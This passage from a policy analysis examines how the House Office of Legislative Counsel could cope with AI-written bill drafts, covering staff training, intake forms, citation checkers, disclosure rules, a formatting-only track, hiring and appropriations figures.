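The Office, the Committee on House Administration and the House's leaders don't appear to have announced any measure in response to Politico's article. The committee held a hearing on AI two months before the article, *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026), but it concerned Congress's researchers rather than its drafting lawyers. Most published proposals that would help the Office are older than the article and deal with its workload in general. Several of the more obvious ideas for AI drafts, such as requiring disclosure that a chatbot wrote the text, have no known sponsor.

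### Before a draft reaches the Office

The Office already teaches staff a classroom course, Leg Counsel 201, through the House's Staff Academy. Burke told appropriators in April 2025 that the Office planned to add a 301 course on the later stages of drafting. If the Office's own lawyers teach these classes, each session takes time they could spend drafting.

In March 2026, Wilson asked House appropriators for $1 million to create a separate training office called C-TECH (*Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Its six staff would run AI courses and office hours for members' offices and committees. In February 2026, Microsoft began teaching House staff to use Copilot, but Wilson said staff in every session she has taught feel behind and unsure what the rules allow.

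C-TECH would be an expensive way to help the Office. The Office spends about 93 percent of its budget on staff, or very roughly $173,000 a year for each of its 101 lawyers and support staff, so $1 million would pay for almost six more people. If a bad AI draft takes a lawyer 4 extra hours, as in the invented example of the twelve-page bill, C-TECH would have to prevent about 2,700 such drafts a year, or one in eight of all requests, to save as many hours as six new lawyers would add. That seems unlikely, though Wilson wants C-TECH to help with much more than drafting. The training also wouldn't reach the lobbyists who supply text, and it could increase the load, because staff who become comfortable with Copilot may draft more bills with it.

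A staffer could instead send the Office a description of the policy and leave the statutory text to its lawyers. No identified person or body has proposed this as a rule for AI drafts, although Ward Hussey insisted on something like it for tax bills. For the ambulance bill, the description might read:

The programme would pay half the cost of a new ambulance in rural counties. Counties and private companies would both qualify. The health department would run the programme, starting a year after enactment. It has not been decided whether DC and the territories would take part.

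The last sentence is probably the most useful to the lawyer, and a chatbot's bill probably wouldn't contain it. The Office could turn the questions in its drafting guide into a one-page form at almost no cost. It couldn't refuse statutory text altogether, because its charter requires it to advise on drafts by others, and some clients will insist on their own wording. A hurried staffer might also have a chatbot fill in the form, including decisions the member never made. But the member could check the form in two minutes, because it is one page of plain English, while few members would check a twelve-page bill.

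There is also no known proposal to check citations in drafts automatically before staff send them. The closest idea, listed in the American Governance Institute's *Policy Proposals to Consider for Inclusion in the FY 2027 Appropriations Bills*, is to make the Comparative Print Suite, the House software that applies a bill to current law, available to the public. If the public could also upload drafts, a trade association could test its own text before sending it to a member.

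A simpler checker could look up each citation and show the sender the heading of the section it found. Someone who cited section 1862 of title 42 in a bill about hearing aids would then see that it is about the National Science Foundation. The Office of the Clerk's *Adopting Standardized Formats for Legislative Documents* (2026) describes work that should make such lookups easier. Congress is gradually adopting USLM, a common format that labels the parts of a legal document so that software can recognise them. The United States Code already uses it. A chatbot's bill normally arrives without those labels, so the checker would still have to work out what each citation refers to.

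No one has published a cost for such a checker, and false alarms like those the Suite produces could make people ignore it. A sender could also paste each error message back into the chatbot until the messages stopped. The draft would then reach the Office with tidy citations but the same unexamined policy, and the lawyer would no longer have citation errors as an early sign that nobody had read the draft.

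Requiring staffers to disclose AI use would take even less work, since the Office could add a question to its request form. No one appears to have proposed this for drafts sent to the Office. It is also absent from the brief summaries of outside witnesses' requests to House appropriators in the American Governance Institute's *Legislative branch appropriations documents*. Many staffers would be unable or unwilling to answer accurately, and the lawyer would have to check the draft whatever they said. Disclosure would therefore help more with counting AI drafts than with correcting them.

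A better question for the form might be who in the member's office has read the whole draft and can explain it. The staffer knows the answer, and it would help the lawyer decide whether to start with the text or a phone call.

A California lawmaker wants to go further and ban the use of AI to write the state's laws, according to WCBE's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). A ban in the House would rely on drafters' honesty, as disclosure would, because nobody has shown that a detector works on statutory text. It would also stop the subcommittee aide who uses Copilot to write short spending amendments, even though those amendments probably give the Office little trouble. And it would reverse the House's current direction. According to Harris's *Next Steps on New AI Rules*, the rules that the House adopted in January 2025 direct its officers to keep advancing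 AI tools for "efficient legislative drafting", among other purposes.

### When a request arrives

The Office has already adopted one measure, the "formatting only" track, which skips legal review. Burke said the track frees the lawyers' time and helps the House Clerk and the Government Publishing Office, which prints bills, process text that the Office didn't write.

This could save the Office a lot of time. In the earlier example, full review of the twelve-page ambulance bill took 16 hours. If formatting it instead took 2 hours, the Office would save 14, though all these numbers are invented. Members introduce many bills mainly to show where they stand, and full legal review of a bill that nobody expects to pass may be a poor use of a specialist's time.

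But the same track could carry a chatbot's errors into an introduced bill. Suppose a draft amends section 1862 of title 42 when it should amend section 1862 of the Social Security Act. The staffer, who hasn't read it closely, asks for formatting only. The Office corrects the headings and indentation and, unless somebody notices the citation, returns a file that looks like any other House bill, which the member then introduces. The track may well attract such drafts, because a chatbot's text looks finished and staffers may believe it needs only formatting.

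Most of these bills will die in committee with their errors uncorrected. If a committee takes one up, its staff will normally ask the Office for a proper review. The greater danger is probably that someone will reuse the text. A lawyer who finds the ambulance bill in 2027 might assume from its perfect House style that a colleague had checked it, unless the Office's records show otherwise.

The Office could reduce that risk by running every formatting-only draft through the Suite and returning the error messages without legal advice. It could also label the file as not reviewed by a lawyer. Burke's testimony mentions neither safeguard, and no identified person or body has proposed them.

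Burke also wanted a "floater team" of two or three lawyers whom the Office could move each week to whichever subject had the worst backlog. At the Office's average cost per employee, the team would cost between $350,000 and $520,000 a year. Burke hoped to create it soon, but only after the Office had filled its most urgent vacancies.

The team would help more with a rush of simple bills than with a rush of bad AI drafts. A lawyer who usually works on another subject may not know that Medicare's section numbers differ between the Social Security Act and the U.S. Code, or which definitions of "State" apply in the surrounding provisions. She would have to look these up or interrupt a health specialist to ask. The team could still take the easier requests and leave the suspicious ones to the specialists.

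The Office and the Clerk are also taking part in a Legislative Drafting Study, which could lead to a shared portal or other new software for lawyers and their clients. In April 2025 the Office was still waiting for the study's plan and funding recommendations, so the cost was not yet known. A portal could combine several of the cheaper ideas, such as the one-page policy form, the citation check and the question about who has read the draft. It could also keep the lawyer's questions beside the provisions they concern, so that a staffer can forward them to a lobbyist without retyping.

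Staffers could undermine the portal by continuing to send email. The portal might also make sending a draft so easy that requests increase. The Office would have to keep each client's material separate.

### More lawyers and more money

Hiring is the most direct remedy, and the Office has already done a lot of it. Burke expected hiring in fiscal 2025 and 2026 to give the Office about 25 percent more attorneys than it had at the start of the 118th Congress. But more funding doesn't increase drafting capacity right away, because most new attorneys need training and only a limited number of former attorneys can be rehired. Burke also said that the cost of housing and childcare around Washington was hurting morale, which makes it harder to keep trained staff.

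Stockwell (2026), writing for the Bipartisan Policy Center's advocacy arm, asked appropriators for more money and new resources for the Office but named no amount. The request cites rising demand and the *Loper Bright* decision but doesn't mention AI. Burke had also told appropriators that the decision could mean more detailed bills and more work, according to Roll Call's *congressional agencies look for boost amid government downsizing* (2025). Stockwell's claim that requests "have skyrocketed" appeared in the same words in BPC Action's *Letter to Legislative Branch Subcommittee May 2025* (2025). It fitted the figures much better then, soon after Burke had reported the 72 percent surge.

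For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the office $18.74 million, slightly more than the $18.4 million Burke had requested. The House Appropriations Committee approved the office's full request for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service.

| Account | Fiscal 2026 | Budget request for fiscal 2027 | House committee's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Office | $18.74 million | $19.20 million | $19.20 million |
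| House committees, except Appropriations | $184.8 million | $191.0 million | $174.8 million |
| House Modernization Initiatives Account | $4 million | $10 million | $4 million |

The Office would get a 2.5 percent increase, or $462,000, in a bill that would cut the legislative branch's comparable funding by 1.7 percent overall. The increase would pay for two or three more people if existing staff got no raise. A 2 percent raise for existing staff would use about three-quarters of it. The 14 extra attorneys in the worst case of the earlier workload estimate would cost at least $2.4 million a year, though nobody knows whether that case is realistic.

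The committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 28 on 20 May, but the full House had not voted on it by 30 July. The Senate traditionally does not change the House's own budget, so the Office's figure will probably stay the same if Congress passes a full-year bill. But Congress has settled the legislative branch's funding by 1 October for only six of the 30 fiscal years from 1997 to 2026. When it misses that date, a stopgap law usually keeps offices' funding at the previous year's level, which for the Office would be $18.74 million.

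The Modernization Initiatives Account has paid for technology projects, including a new portal for committees, and would be an obvious source of money for a drafting portal. Stockwell asked for $10 million for the account, the same as the budget request, but the committee's bill would keep its funding at $4 million.

### AI tools for the Office's lawyers

Wilson's proposed experimentation fund would give eight support offices a total of $650,000 to try AI tools. The Congressional Budget Office would get $250,000, the Congressional Research Service $100,000, and the Office and five others $50,000 each. The staff who do the substantive work would run the tests. At the Office, these would be the drafting lawyers, who could, for example, give two tools the same old drafts and count how many bad definitions each found.

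The $50,000 would be available for only one year, and the Office could lose it before getting permission to use the second product. Wilson says in the same testimony that the House often takes more than a year to authorise a new tool, and that some applicants never get a formal answer. Wilson separately asked for $500,000 to hire more reviewers and speed up reviews of low-risk tools, and the fund would probably need that reform to work. The plan would also take time from experienced lawyers, who have the least to spare. The committee's bill gives the Office exactly the amount in the budget request, so the committee doesn't seem to have added the $50,000.

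Wilson argues that offices should not demand perfect accuracy before they use AI, because no system can meet that standard. This is persuasive for a tool that highlights suspicious provisions, since a lawyer who still checks the draft loses little if the tool misses some. It is less persuasive for a tool that writes the text, because she might miss a plausible error.

People who want AI in Congress also disagree about whether Congress should build its own tools. Lorelei Kelly of the Public Good Group asked appropriators for money to develop public-interest AI tools for Congress, according to the American Governance Institute. Wilson urged them not to pay for custom models through multi-year contracts, arguing that the models would be out of date on delivery. Wilson is probably right that custom models would soon be outdated, given how quickly commercial models improve. But the Office's duty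 of confidentiality favours tools that the House controls. A commercial model that runs inside the House's systems might satisfy both concerns.

### Whether Congress needs tools or people

The more hopeful case for AI builds on TaxProf Blog's suggestion that chatbots could restore some of Congress's lost drafting capacity if people used them in a dialogue with expert drafters. For example, the lawyer and the staffer could work on the ambulance bill together, using an approved model. The lawyer might ask whether private companies should qualify. The model would draft both versions, and the lawyer would point out that including companies requires a new formula for dividing the money. The staffer could then see the consequences of each choice, which Hussey's clients had to imagine from a conversation, and report back to the member that afternoon.

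Unlike a citation checker, that process would reduce the time lawyers spend on questions as well as on wording. But the Office would need a tool it trusts with clients' drafts, and its lawyers would need time for working sessions. Burke says they already lack that time.

The argument for putting people first begins with the staff and expertise Congress has lost. TaxProf Blog cites George Yin's finding that committee staff grew rapidly in the 1970s and shrank after the Republican victory of 1994, especially at the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, calls for Congress to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment, a nonpartisan body that advised members on science and technology until Congress closed it in 1995. Liberal Currents' *Congress Needs Its Tech Experts Back* also calls for this and notes that the law authorising the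 office is still in force but has no funding.

Neither article is about drafting bills. Technology experts could help members and staff settle a policy before anyone turns it into statutory text, but only on the subjects they cover, and they couldn't correct a citation to the Social Security Act. Committee staff help settle policy on all kinds of legislation. If the ambulance bill came from a health committee's expert, she could probably say immediately whether private companies should qualify and why, while a junior staffer with a chatbot's draft might need a week to find out. More committee experts would therefore save the Office time on the questions that software can't answer, but the House committee's bill would cut the budget for most committees by $10 million and set aside the same amount to renovate hearing rooms.
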